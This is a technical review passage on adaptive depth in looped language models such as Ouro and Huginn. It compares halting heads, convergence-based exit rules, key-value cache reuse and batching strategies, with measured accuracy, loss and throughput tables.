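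Neighbouring tokens mostly stopped at the same depth, and jumps of two or more iterations were very rare. Mishra and colleagues conclude that Ouro behaves roughly like a model with a fixed, lower depth. But the agreement between neighbours adds little support for this conclusion. If 80% of tokens stop at iteration 2 and the rest at iteration 3, two tokens picked at random will stop at the same depth 68% of the time, and a jump of two is impossible.

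*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) recorded exit depths for Ouro and Huginn on three workloads: Alpaca's instructions, ShareGPT's chat conversations and ArXiv papers. At a given threshold, the type of text made little difference to the distribution of each model's exit depths, but individual tokens within each workload could still exit at very different depths.

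### Possible causes of the clustering

The formula from the theory section offers one explanation. A token with the same loss at every iteration gets an even exit distribution, so it stops at iteration 2 for both q = 0.3 and q = 0.5. If each iteration lowers the loss by 0.01 nats, the stop at q = 0.5 moves to iteration 3, which matches the counts. An even distribution would also produce no exits at iteration 1, because that iteration's probability of 0.25 is below both thresholds.

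Running the model at a lower threshold tests this explanation. At q = 0.05, a token with an even or nearly even distribution would stop at iteration 1. Wu and colleagues ran Ouro at that threshold and found an average of 2.44 iterations. This fits Zhu and colleagues' MMLU results, in which the average probability for iteration 1 was only 0.0004.

Ouro's second training stage, which bases its labels on how much the latest iteration reduced the loss, explains the counts better. A reduction of 0.01 nats gives a label of 0.56 for continuing, so the best stopping probability is 0.44. If the head almost never stops at iteration 1, the cumulative stopping probability is 0.44 after iteration 2 and 0.68 after iteration 3. The table shows the exit depth predicted by each explanation alongside the measured averages.

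| Exit distribution | q = 0.05 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, equal losses | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Formula, 0.01 nats gained per iteration, β = 0.05 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second-stage labels, 0.01 nats gained per iteration | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| MMLU average from Zhu and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Measured average depth | 2.44 | 2.21–2.39 | 2.83–3.05 |

Wu and colleagues measured the average at q = 0.05, and Mishra and colleagues measured the averages at the higher thresholds. These averages can't all describe the same model on the same text, because raising q never makes a token stop earlier. One possible reason for the mismatch is that Ouro predicted Wu and colleagues' text poorly, with a loss of 1.25 BPB even at full depth, while benchmark prompts and the model's own answers are probably easier to predict. Mishra and colleagues also let later tokens read incomplete cache entries, which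 changes the states that the halting head reads.

Ouro's average loss also falls substantially with depth. Wu and colleagues' figures imply about 1.76 BPB when every token stops at iteration 2, 1.33 at iteration 3 and 1.25 at iteration 4. For a four-byte token, the last iteration lowers the loss by about 0.2 nats. With β = 0.05, the formula would make iteration 4 about 70 times as likely as iteration 3, so a token with these losses would run to the cap. Most tokens may gain much less than the average while a minority gain much more. Counting the same model's exits before and after the second stage would show how much of the clustering comes from the labels.

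### How well the halting head places its exits

The halting head can be useful even if most tokens stop at the same iteration, as long as it runs the right minority for longer. Wu and colleagues' test provides strong evidence that it does. With its halting head, Ouro scored 1.271 BPB at an average of 2.44 iterations. Randomly assigning tokens to two or three iterations, with the same average, would score 1.571. The head also did better than stopping every token at iteration 3 and came within 0.02 BPB of full depth.

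Part of this lead probably comes from Ouro's joint training, in which each iteration learns mainly from the tokens likely to stop there. Iteration 2 may therefore predict poorly on tokens that the head would send further, which makes a fixed depth of two look worse. Wu and colleagues point out that their comparison runs Ouro's weights for fewer iterations instead of using a model trained for that depth. In their own models, training for three iterations removed most of the halting head's advantage.

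Mishra and colleagues' benchmark results also suggest that the deeper exits help. The next table shows single-attempt accuracy, averaged over the generation benchmarks, with early exit applied to both prompt and answer at q = 0.3. The baseline is a mixture in which each question runs entirely at either two or three iterations, and its accuracy is calculated from the fixed-depth scores.

| Model | Average iterations | Halting head (%) | Mixture of questions (%) |
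|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 2.63 | 58.0 | 51.4 |
| 1.4B-Thinking | 2.31 | 46.7 | 41.9 |
| 2.6B-Thinking | 2.30 | 58.5 | 52.8 |

At q = 0.5, the lead shrinks to between 0.2 and 1.9 points. Most of the benefit at q = 0.3 might come from having some deeper tokens in every answer, rather than from which tokens the head selects. A shuffle test could separate these two effects, but Mishra and colleagues didn't run one.

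*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared Ouro's halting head with random assignment of depths to whole questions. The experiment averaged the head's output over each prompt to choose one depth per question, then compared the results with 100 random assignments that used the same number of questions at each depth. On 50 held-out questions, the head scored higher than random assignment only once, by 88% to 86.1% at an average of 3.52 iterations. That difference is too small to mean much with so few questions. A probe trained to predict the smallest sufficient depth did no better than the head.

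This result is compatible with the evidence from single tokens. If a question contains a few tokens that need four iterations and many that need two, averaging the head's output over the prompt hides most of that difference. But the result suggests that Ouro's halting head is a poor guide to which whole questions need more depth.

### The halting head against post-hoc rules

Popescu and colleagues compared the halting head with post-hoc rules on six multiple-choice benchmarks and both sizes of Ouro, giving 12 model-benchmark pairs. The rules used the model's confidence or how much its predictions or hidden states changed between iterations. They chose thresholds on validation questions and tested them on separate questions.

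The best post-hoc rule was more accurate than the halting head and used fewer iterations in three of the 12 pairs. The halting head was better on both measures in two pairs, and in another it matched the rule's accuracy with fewer iterations. In the other six pairs, the more accurate method used more iterations. The rule was more accurate in two of these and the halting head in four. The table shows the five pairs in which one method was better on both measures.

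| Model and benchmark | Halting head: accuracy (%) | Halting head: iterations | Post-hoc rule: accuracy (%) | Post-hoc rule: iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, HellaSwag | 72.8 | 3.94 | 72.9 | 3.13 |
| 1.4B, ARC-Easy | 82.9 | 2.72 | 83.2 | 2.69 |
| 2.6B, MMLU | 74.4 | 3.33 | 74.7 | 3.30 |
| 1.4B, MMLU | 67.6 | 3.75 | 67.3 | 3.86 |
| 1.4B, ARC-Challenge | 59.8 | 2.65 | 59.5 | 3.12 |

Most of these differences are small, and each figure comes from a single run. The post-hoc rule was at most 0.3 points more accurate than the head. The head's largest lead was 1.8 points, on OpenBookQA with the 2.6B model, but the head used 1.15 more iterations there. The comparison also favours the rules because it uses the best of several, and a user would have to know in advance which one to pick.

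Rules based on hidden-state movement were the best post-hoc rules in eight of the 12 pairs. But on the arithmetic task MANO, such a rule ran almost to the cap, while confidence rules stopped early. A good exit signal for one looped model may therefore work badly in another.

The method of choosing the threshold can also decide which signal wins. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* tested this on the 1.4B model with 8,517 held-out questions from three benchmarks. It compared Ouro's halting head with a probe trained to predict whether the current answer would stay the same through every later iteration. The thresholds had to keep the loss of accuracy within one percentage point of full depth, under one of two selection rules:

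- **Measured loss only:** The loss on the development questions had to be at most one point. The halting head then saved more, by 2.2% of the full four-iteration computation.
- **Measured loss and an upper bound:** A statistical estimate of the largest plausible loss also had to be at most one point. The probe then saved more, by 5.3%, or about 0.2 iterations per question.

Most settings chosen under the looser rule lost more than the allowed one point on the test questions. Under the stricter rule, the probe was not clearly better than a KL rule that needs no training and stops when the answer probabilities barely change. The probe also transferred less well than the halting head. On Social IQa, a benchmark not used to develop the probe, it lost 3.26 points, while the halting head stayed within the limit.

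*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) fine-tuned the 1.4B Ouro model to choose from a list of options, with a prediction after each of eight iterations, and left its halting head unchanged. With this head, the model kept its full-depth accuracy of 72.0% while using an average of 4.5 iterations. A fixed depth of four reached 71.6%, so most of the saving was available without a halting head.

### Settling in a model without a halting loss

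Different tokens can settle at different depths even when nothing in training encourages early stopping. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) trained a looped model with 57 million weights on 12.9 billion tokens of web text. The number of iterations varied at random around eight, and only the last iteration's prediction counted towards the loss.

Logan counted a token as still changing if the KL divergence between its last two predictions was above 0.001. The table compares this measure with the loss when every token stops at the same iteration.

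| Iteration | Tokens still changing (%) | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8 | 3.371 |
| 4 | 96.3 | 3.217 |
| 6 | 72.7 | – |
| 7 | 33.0 | – |
| 8 | 10.0 | 3.202 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 3.203 |

Logan concludes that the median token settles by iteration 6. Iteration 7 changes the prediction by more than the threshold for only a third of tokens, so most predictions were already nearly final after iteration 6. A stopping rule still has to run iteration 7 to measure this change. About 10% of tokens are still changing at iteration 8.

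A convergence rule stopped computation earliest on spaces, after 3.58 iterations on average, followed by numerals at 3.81, punctuation at 4.16 and words at 4.25, a range of only 0.67 iterations. In a smaller model trained on simple children's stories, numerals stopped last, so the order depends on the text or the model.

Logan then compared three ways of assigning depth with the weights frozen. The first gives every token the same depth. The second, the convergence rule, stops processing a token once its prediction changes by less than a set amount. The third uses a trained linear router to predict from the token's state whether the most probable next token will still change. The table gives the loss at each fixed depth and the difference in loss for the other two methods at the same average depth.

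| Average iterations | Loss at fixed depth (nats) | Change with convergence rule | Change with router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.272 | −0.041 | +0.113 |
| 4 | 3.203 | −0.002 | +0.110 |
| 5 | 3.199 | −0.007 | +0.069 |
| 6 | 3.196 | −0.006 | +0.040 |
| 7 | 3.192 | −0.003 | +0.018 |

The loss in this test is 3.189 when every token gets eight iterations. Logan reports that the convergence rule matches this at an average of 4.94 iterations, a 38% reduction, while the router needs 7.99. The saving appears slightly smaller in the table, where the rule's loss is 3.192 at an average of five iterations and reaches 3.189 only at seven.

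Most of the possible saving in computation does not require an exit rule. Stopping every token at iteration 4 halves the computation and raises the loss by only 0.014 nats. At an average of four iterations, the convergence rule's loss is just 0.002 nats lower than that of a fixed depth. Its clearest advantage is at an average of three iterations, where it lowers the loss by 0.041 nats.

At every average depth, the router does worse than a fixed depth. Even when it averages seven iterations, its loss of 3.210 is higher than the loss from stopping every token at iteration 4, so it must be stopping some tokens much too early. By contrast, Popescu and colleagues' new halting heads on frozen MANO models stopped early with almost no loss of accuracy. Those models had learned to predict after every iteration, and each problem had one correct answer. The best heads were also trained on the prediction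 losses, whereas Logan's router was trained only to predict whether the most probable token would change. That token may stay the same even while the loss keeps falling.

The allocation results come from one small model and one training run, so they are weak evidence that trained routers fail in general. But they show that a rule based on a model's actual predictions can beat a router that has to forecast them.

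### Settling in larger looped models

Geiping and colleagues used a similar convergence rule on Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights and also had no halting loss. Early stopping lowered its score only from 5.63 to 5.56 on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten. This supports the rule as a way to stop early, but the comparison doesn't include a fixed depth equal to the rule's average depth.

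Huginn's hidden states also settle at different rates from token to token. In one unsafe question that Geiping and colleagues examined, the states settled slowly on the key word "wrong" and at the start of the model's answer. Three identical full stops in a row settled at different rates, so the rate depends on the context as well as the token. Some states never settled at a fixed point but circled through a repeating pattern or drifted steadily in one direction. An exit rule based on hidden-state movement could keep such a token running even if its prediction had stopped changing.

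Olszowiec and colleagues compared Huginn with seven other looped models and found that its predictions settled unusually late. Only 33% of its answer tokens had reached their final top prediction after iteration 1, and the share did not reach 90% until iteration 8 to 11 of 16. In six of the other models, including all four versions of Ouro, 76% to 89% of answer tokens had reached their final top prediction after iteration 1. Ouro's halting head signalled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 iterations later. They ran Ouro for six iterations instead of its usual four, so this delay isn't directly comparable with Mishra and colleagues' counts.

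A model can need more than one iteration to answer well even when one is enough to settle its top prediction on most tokens. If 89% of tokens had the same top prediction after one iteration as at full depth, and errors were independent, a 100-token answer written at one iteration would match the full-depth answer about once in 100,000 attempts. This helps explain why the Ouro-Thinking models nearly fail at one iteration, even though most of their tokens need only one.

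*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports the same kind of settling in RecursiveGPT-Large, a model with 404 million weights that applies one layer block 24 times. The model had no halting loss and always ran all 24 iterations in training. For 65,536 tokens from training documents, the researchers read out the model's top prediction after every iteration and recorded the iteration after which it no longer changed.

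About half the tokens had settled by iteration 16, 70.1% by iteration 22 and 80.9% by iteration 23. The remaining 19.1%, the largest group, settled only at the last iteration. The next largest groups settled at iteration 14 (13.5%) and iteration 23 (10.8%). Gülbahar and colleagues suggest that adaptive halting could save substantial computation.

The saving is uncertain because these settling depths are calculated from the final prediction, which isn't available to a stopping rule. The model had also seen the documents in training, up to ten times each, and its predictions on new text might settle differently. The model learned to predict only after iteration 24, and each iteration has its own normalisation weights, so the last iterations may convert the state into a form the prediction head can read. This could make many tokens settle late, whether they are easy or hard.

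### Hard tokens or slow states

For saving computation, a late-settling token counts as hard only if the remaining iterations lower its loss. Logan's results suggest that most late changes do little. At iteration 4, the predictions for 96.3% of tokens are still changing, but running every token to iteration 8 lowers the average loss by only 0.015 nats. Similarly, the convergence rule clearly beats fixed depth at an average of three iterations, but by at most 0.007 nats at averages of four or more. Changes in the prediction therefore help identify which tokens need a third or fourth iteration, but are much less useful for identifying which need an eighth.

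Settling time also depends on where the loop starts. When Geiping and colleagues started Huginn from the previous token's final state instead of random noise, it needed one to two fewer iterations on average to settle. The text and the weights were the same, so token difficulty can't explain the difference.

Training depth may also affect when a token settles. Logan's two models were trained with averages of four and eight iterations, and each stopped improving at about its own average. If this holds more widely, a token that settles at iteration 8 in one model might settle at iteration 4 in another simply because the second model learned to finish sooner. Logan presents this as a hypothesis, since the two models also differ in size and training text.

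A token's state can keep changing after the model has reached its final top prediction. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as large as its first. In the 2.6B Ouro model, 93% to 96% of tokens settled, compared with only 10% to 19% in the 1.4B model, even though both models usually reach their final top prediction at iteration 1. Problem difficulty also had little effect, as the share of tokens that settled differed by less than three percentage points between the easiest and hardest levels of the MATH competition problems in every model.

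Other results do link late settling to difficulty. In Huginn, the top prediction changed 1.3 times per token on arithmetic problems with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times on problems with three-digit numbers. On MANO, Popescu and colleagues measured rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.87 between the number of operations and how much the prediction changed at each iteration. The correlations were 0.35 and 0.69 for hidden-state movement, and 1.00 and 0.98 for next-token entropy. Settling is therefore a better sign of difficulty when researchers measure it on predictions rather than hidden states, at least on problems with one correct answer.

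Gan and colleagues also found that answers settled later on harder items. However, answers that settled late were correct less often, so some of the extra iterations go to items that the model still gets wrong. These items are hard as measured by error rate, but stopping early on them may reduce accuracy only slightly.

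## Evidence from measured inference cost

A token that stops after two of eight iterations needs only a quarter of the loop's arithmetic, but the saving in time and memory can be much smaller. During text generation, a stopped token leaves gaps in the key-value cache. Servers also process many tokens together, so a token that stops early usually has to wait for the slowest one.

### Sharing cache entries between iterations

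When the 1.4B Ouro model caches keys and values separately for each of its four iterations, it stores 768 KiB per token, or 3 GiB for 4,096 tokens. Zhu and colleagues tried keeping only one iteration's keys and values for each generated token, which later tokens then read at all four iterations. Ouro scored 78.85% on GSM8K with the last iteration's entries and 18.73% with the first iteration's, compared with 78.92% with the full cache. Keeping only the last iteration's entries cuts the memory for generated tokens to a quarter, but it saves no computation, because each token must still run all four iterations to produce them.

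Later tests did not reproduce the good result. Mishra and colleagues cite *Memory-Efficient Looped Transformer* (Vendrell and colleagues, 2026), in which last-iteration reuse reduced Ouro's scores to zero on many benchmarks. They found the same collapse themselves. In *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis compared three cache layouts on GSM8K. Every token ran four iterations in Ouro and 16 in Huginn. The table gives the cache size for 4,096 tokens.

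| Entries kept per token and layer | Ouro 1.4B: cache (GiB) | Ouro 1.4B: accuracy (%) | Huginn: cache (GiB) | Huginn: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each iteration | 3.00 | 78.09 | 5.48 | 30.93 |
| One, overwritten at each iteration | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 32.52 |
| One for the first iteration, one for all later ones | 1.50 | 72.40 | 0.97 | 32.83 |

Sharing cache entries does not reduce Huginn's accuracy, but Ouro fails almost completely with a single entry. This conflicts with the results of Zhu and colleagues, which may be partly because they shared entries only between generated tokens and not in the prompt. But when they extended sharing to the prompt, they reported a loss of only about ten points, far smaller than Ouro's loss in the table. Vendrell and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by training Ouro with a shared cache.

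### Reusing a stopped token's deepest entry

Mishra and colleagues fill the gaps without discarding the earlier iterations' entries. Their method, Ragged KV, follows the rule that Geiping and colleagues used for Huginn. If an earlier token stopped at iteration e, a later token at iteration d reads the entry from iteration

$$b = \min(d, e)$$

For example, if the earlier token stopped at iteration 2, the later token reads the earlier token's second entry at iterations 2, 3 and 4. A table of memory addresses points the missing entries to the existing one, so the software does not copy anything.

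Unlike with a single shared entry, a token at iteration 1 still reads other tokens' first-iteration entries, as it did in training. This seems to matter a great deal for Ouro, whose score was again close to zero when Mishra and colleagues let tokens stop early but kept only the exit iteration's entry for each generated token.

The next table gives single-attempt accuracy averaged over each model's generation benchmarks. The prompt always runs at full depth, and generated tokens stop at q = 0.5.

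| Model | Fixed depth of 3 (%) | Fixed depth of 4 (%) | Early exit (%) | Average iterations with early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 60.5 | 64.2 | 62.9 | 3.05 |
| 2.6B | 71.1 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 3.03 |
| 1.4B-Thinking | 51.4 | 52.7 | 52.3 | 2.92 |
| 2.6B-Thinking | 61.8 | 62.1 | 62.3 | 2.83 |

The 2.6B-Thinking model matches its full-depth performance with 29% fewer iterations, and Mishra and colleagues base their claim of saving up to 30% of computation and cache memory on this result. But a fixed depth of three iterations saves 25%. Early exit scores 0.5 to 2.4 points higher than this fixed depth at about the same average depth, though the 0.5-point gap could easily be due to chance. The percentages also exclude the prompt. In one run with 1,812 prompt tokens and 8,192 generated tokens, the generated tokens averaged 2.25 iterations, or 56% of full depth, but the whole cache, including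 the prompt, was 64% of its full size.

Stopping early on the prompt is riskier. The 2.6B base model failed badly when its prompt tokens could stop early, but running the first two tokens at full depth restored most of its accuracy. Wu and colleagues found the same weakness. At q = 0.05, this model stopped after one iteration on the first token of 1,244 of 1,288 passages. With skipped entries left missing, its loss rose by 0.264 BPB, but by only 0.111 BPB if the first token kept all its entries. Every later token can attend to the first one, so an error there can affect the whole text.

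Wu and colleagues also tested missing entries in their own models, which they trained with PonderNet's loss and a strong prior. The models generated one sequence at a time after a 512-token prompt. When the skipped entries stayed missing, the models were 0.028 to 0.043 BPB worse than the headless model at the same average depth. With reuse, they were 0.019 to 0.022 BPB better than the headless model. Reuse added at most about 2% to the generation time.

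Another option is to compute the missing keys and values at every layer from the token's last state. Schuster and colleagues used this method in ordinary transformers, where it worked much better than copying the finished keys and values. In looped models, copying works better. On the 1.4B Ouro model at q = 0.05, recomputing from the last state raised the loss by 1.56 BPB, while copying raised it by 0.077. With recomputation, most layers receive a state that they were not trained to take as input.

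It is still unclear why reuse works so well. Wu and colleagues measured how much a token's keys and values would have changed if the token had continued. In their models, the average change was 13–18% for keys and 20–26% for values. But reuse also worked in models where the changes were two to three times as large, so small changes can't be the whole explanation.

### Training with the gaps

Reuse still creates a mismatch with training, where every token has entries at every iteration. Mishra and colleagues expected this to matter most for their batch-penalty models, where neighbouring tokens often stop at very different depths. They therefore alternated two kinds of training step:

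1. An ordinary step runs every token to the cap and trains both the layers and the halting head, including the penalty towards the prior.
2. A second step samples a stopping point for each token from its exit distribution, fills the gaps by reuse, and trains only on the prediction at that stopping point.

This required no extra computation in training. With these steps, the batch-penalty model's perplexity was lower with early exit than at full depth, and its average depth fell slightly. The per-token-penalty model changed little because most of its tokens already stopped at similar depths. Two more elaborate methods also gave the halting head feedback from predictions made with gaps in the cache. They used more computation and differed by only about 0.02 in perplexity.

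Looped state-space models, such as the Mamba models in CHASE, have a related problem with their running summaries of the text. If each iteration has its own summary, a token that stops at iteration 2 is missing from the summaries for iterations 3 and 4 when a later token runs those iterations. Ragged KV's solution does not apply directly, because a summary mixes all earlier tokens together and has no separate entry for the software to point to. The possible memory saving is also smaller, since a summary does not grow with the length of the text.

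### Waiting for the deepest token

Servers process sequences in batches because reading a model's weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic for a single token. With a batch, the server reads the weights once for all the tokens it is processing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary transformer, on one H100 GPU. The model generated 24.1 tokens per second with one request at a time and 653.5 with a fixed batch of 32. A method that speeds up single requests but interferes with batching can therefore lose far more throughput than it gains.

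Each pass through a model produces one new token for every sequence in the batch. Suppose four tokens share a pass and need 2, 2, 3 and 8 iterations, with a cap of eight. The average is 3.75, which is 53% below the cap, but the pass takes as long as one without early exit because it can't finish until the fourth token has run all eight iterations. The table compares three ways of running this batch.

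| Method | Iterations in sequence | Token-iterations computed | Tokens finished in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped tokens stay in the batch | 8 | 32 | 4 |
| Stopped tokens leave the batch | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| New tokens take the free places | 8 | 32 | about 8.5 |

The last row assumes that the new tokens also need 3.75 iterations on average. Only the method in that row roughly doubles the output. Removing stopped tokens halves the arithmetic, but the last five iterations still run one after another for a single token.

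Larger batches make the wait longer. If F(d) is the share of tokens that stop by iteration d and the tokens' depths are independent, a batch of B tokens has finished by iteration d with probability F(d) to the power B. The average number of iterations per pass is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max N] = \sum_{d=0}^{T-1} \left(1 - F(d)^B\right)$$

where F(0) is zero. Suppose 80% of tokens stop at iteration 2 and the rest at iteration 3, much like the Ouro-Thinking models at q = 0.3. The average is 2.2 iterations, but 32 tokens all stop at iteration 2 in fewer than one pass in a thousand. Nearly every pass therefore runs three iterations, the same as a fixed depth of three, which would also give every token the third iteration's prediction.

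### What the wait costs

Wu and colleagues measured these costs in their own models with a cap of eight iterations. The next table gives speeds for the 370-million-parameter model at q = 0.3, relative to running all eight.

| Task | Average iterations | Deepest token | Speed with early exit | Speed at a fixed depth equal to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating 1 sequence | 2.59 | 5 | 2.08× | 2.17× |
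| Generating 32 sequences | 2.48 | 6 | 1.62× | 2.25× |
| Reading one 2,048-token prompt | 2.93 | 6 | 1.18× | 1.96× |

With one sequence, there is no wait for others to finish, so early exit achieves nearly all of the possible speedup. With 32 sequences, about half of the possible gain over full depth disappears. The loss is larger when the model reads a prompt, because 2,048 tokens share the pass and at least one of them almost always runs deep. Even the fixed-depth speedups are below the ratio of iterations, which would be 3.2 for an average of 2.48 iterations compared with eight, because the layers before and after the loop take the same time at any depth. For the same reason, a single iteration is only about three times as fast as eight.

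Waiting also changes which model makes a fair comparison, because the headless model could use the same time to run more iterations on every token. The table shows the halting model's lead over the headless model in BPB when both generate text in batches of 32.

| Weights | Average iterations | Iterations per pass | Lead at the average depth | Lead at the depth of the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
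| 140 million | 3.13 | 4.71 | 0.0182 | 0.0004 |
| 370 million | 2.84 | 4.40 | 0.0197 | 0.0010 |
| 770 million | 2.76 | 4.37 | 0.0224 | 0.0030 |

At equal inference cost, the two smaller halting models are practically tied with the headless model. The largest has a small lead, which appeared in all three training runs and which Wu and colleagues estimate is equivalent to about 9% more throughput at equal quality. It has no lead over models trained for a fixed depth. When passes were divided between a model trained for three or four iterations and one trained for five, so that the average cost was the same, the halting model was 0.002 to 0.008 BPB worse than the combination. However, the combination needs two sets of weights in memory instead of one.

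Ouro's saving shrinks in the same way. At q = 0.5, the 2.6B model's loss stays within 0.0005 BPB of its loss at full depth, and its tokens use an average of 3.55 of the four iterations, which saves about 11%. A pass over 32 tokens runs an average of 3.96 iterations, which reduces the saving to 1%.

Mishra and colleagues saw a similar gap in a run with 32 sequences at q = 0.3. Generated tokens averaged 2.25 iterations, but the software executed the block 823 times over 255 passes, or 3.23 times per pass. Full depth would have required 1,020 block executions, and perfect packing would have required 574. Early exit was faster than full depth with 1, 4 and 8 sequences. With 32, as Wu and colleagues note, it was slower even though the block ran less often. Managing the exits evidently took more time than the skipped iterations saved. Mishra and colleagues describe their software as a prototype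 with room for improvement.

Removing stopped tokens from the batch doesn't solve the problem. Schwethelm and colleagues model the time for one iteration over B tokens, each with L earlier tokens to read, as

$$t = \delta + (\gamma + \alpha L)\,B$$

Here δ is the time to read the weights, γ is the arithmetic time per token, and α is the time to read one cache entry. For the 1.4B Ouro model, δ is about 5.4 milliseconds. With 128 earlier tokens, the other terms together equal δ only when the batch reaches about 140 tokens. By this formula, reducing the batch from 32 tokens to 16 shortens an iteration by 9%, from 6.6 to 6.0 milliseconds. This agrees with a test by Wu and colleagues in which removing stopped tokens before each iteration made generation 13–16% slower, because regrouping the batch took more time than the smaller batch saved. With long texts, reading the cache takes a larger share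 of the time, so removing tokens helps more.

### Testing the possible gain before training a halting head

Wu and colleagues also describe a test that limits how much a halting head could gain before anyone trains one. It needs three quantities:

- **The loop's share of the computation, f:** Running t of T iterations costs c(t) = (1 − f) + f·t/T of a full pass. When they timed generation with the 370-million-weight model, f was 0.79.
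- **The waiting factor, R:** This is the number of iterations per pass divided by the average per token. It was 1.55 for this model with 32 sequences. Before training, one has to assume a value.
- **The depth curve, D(t):** This is the loss of a headless looped model when every token runs t iterations.

Generation is faster only if c, the time a pass takes relative to a full pass, is below 1 at the depth of the pass. For a head that averages three iterations, a pass over 32 sequences runs 1.55 × 3 = 4.65 iterations and takes 0.67 times as long as a full pass, so generation could be about 1.5 times as fast.

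The other condition concerns quality and uses the earlier assumption that stopping a token early is never better than running it to the cap. With M for the loss of a good model that always runs to the cap and n for the average number of iterations, the largest possible lead over the headless model is

$$\text{lead} \le D(Rn) - M$$

| Sequences generated together | Iterations per pass | D (BPB) | M (BPB) | Largest possible lead | Measured lead |
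|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.1079 | 1.0808 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| 32 | 4.65 | 1.0930 | 1.0808 | 0.012 | 0.001 |

The test gives an upper limit on the gain, and the real gain can be far lower, as the second row shows. The test is most useful for ruling out a halting head when the depth curve is already flat at the depth a pass would run. It still requires a model without a halting head and a model trained at the cap.

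A halting head has more to gain when loss falls steeply with depth. Ouro's loss falls by 0.318 BPB between 2.44 and 4 iterations, about 16 times the drop in Wu and colleagues' model between 3 and 8. The halting head's lead of 0.300 BPB at q = 0.05, described earlier, applies to one token per pass. Compared with Ouro at a fixed depth of equal inference cost, the lead fell to 0.012 BPB with 32 tokens per pass, and with 2,048 the head was 0.016 BPB worse. Even when loss falls steeply with depth, the head therefore gives no advantage once nearly every pass runs to the maximum number of iterations.

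### Refilling the freed places

When a token stops early, continuous depth batching gives its place to another token before the next iteration instead of waiting for the rest of the batch to finish. Looped models can do this because every iteration uses the same weights, whereas tokens at different depths in an ordinary transformer need different layers. In one recorded Ouro run, a batch of 64 contained 29 tokens at their first iteration, one at its second and 34 at their fourth.

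Bae and colleagues had tested the idea earlier and measured up to 2.06 times the throughput of an ordinary transformer, but without counting the time for prompts, scheduling or cache updates. Schwethelm and colleagues built a complete system that includes these costs. It works as follows:

1. Tokens that have not stopped wait in a queue for their next iteration.
2. When a token stops, the prediction head outputs the next token of that sequence.
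3. This new token joins the queue at iteration 1 and can share a batch with tokens that are further along.
4. While the GPU runs one iteration, the processor prepares the next batch.

The last step requires knowing in advance which tokens will exit, because the system can't prepare a batch before it knows which tokens will be in it. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore trained a new halting head on the frozen Ouro model to signal each exit one iteration ahead. The new head was about as accurate as the original, but every token now runs at least two iterations. Choosing the whole depth before the loop, similar to the early decisions that Moosa and colleagues studied, performed poorly.

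On three workloads (short instructions, chat and long scientific papers), refilling gave Ouro 1.32 to 1.53 times the throughput of ordinary batching at full depth. This was 96–99% of the estimated maximum for the recorded exits. With no early exits, the scheduling reduced throughput by only 1–5% relative to ordinary batching.

Huginn gained a factor of 1.30 to 1.37, but at smaller batch sizes it did better without refilling. Unlike Ouro, Huginn has layers outside the loop, which make up half of its stored layers. Every new token has to pass through them before it can fill a free place, which takes about as long as 1.2 iterations.

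Prompts limit the gain because their tokens always ran at full depth. If processing prompts takes a share a of the total time and generation becomes s times as fast, the overall speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{a + (1 - a)/s}$$

Processing prompts took between 3.7% and 36% of GPU time in these tests. If generation alone became 1.6 times as fast, the overall speedup would be 1.57 at the low end and 1.32 at the high end.

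Schwethelm and colleagues also compared early exit with fixed depths on GSM8K, using Ouro and Huginn. For both models, early exit was more accurate than a fixed depth at every average depth they tested. Ouro kept good accuracy down to about 2.5 of its four iterations, and Huginn down to about 8 of 16. Mishra and colleagues' results are a little less favourable. Their 1.4B model scored 72.4% on GSM8K with early exit at an average of 2.39 iterations, compared with 74.2% at a fixed depth of three and 76.6% at four.

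Ouro's speed and accuracy results come from different set-ups. The speed tests replayed previously recorded exits and used a single shared cache entry per layer, the layout with which Ouro scored 0.23%. A usable system would need a separate entry for each iteration that a token runs, which takes more memory and leaves room for fewer sequences. The extra time may be small, since reuse slowed generation only slightly in Wu and colleagues' tests, but those tests did not include refilling or Ouro's larger cache.

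### Why the measurements disagree

Popescu and colleagues report that early exit made Ouro 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast. If time were proportional to iterations, these speedups would correspond to averages of about 3.2 and 2.5 of the four iterations. Their benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, where the model can stop at the same depth for every token in a question. No token then has to wait for another to finish more iterations, and the model doesn't generate a long answer that would need the missing cache entries. The speedups are therefore compatible with the 1% saving that Wu and colleagues calculated for passes over 32 tokens, where each token has its own exit.

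Continuous depth batching gave different results from Wu and colleagues' partly because refilling removes the wait. Wu and colleagues mentioned refilling as a solution but did not test it. Refilling can't explain the whole difference because it doesn't change where tokens stop. At the threshold where Ouro keeps its BPB, tokens average 3.55 iterations, so perfect refilling could make generation at most 1.13 times as fast. At 2.5 iterations, where Schwethelm and colleagues found good accuracy on GSM8K, the limit is 1.6 times.

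The measure of quality therefore matters at least as much as the batching method, because BPB rises when a model assigns slightly less probability to the text, even if its final answer does not change. The texts also differ, as noted in the comparison of Ouro's exit depths.

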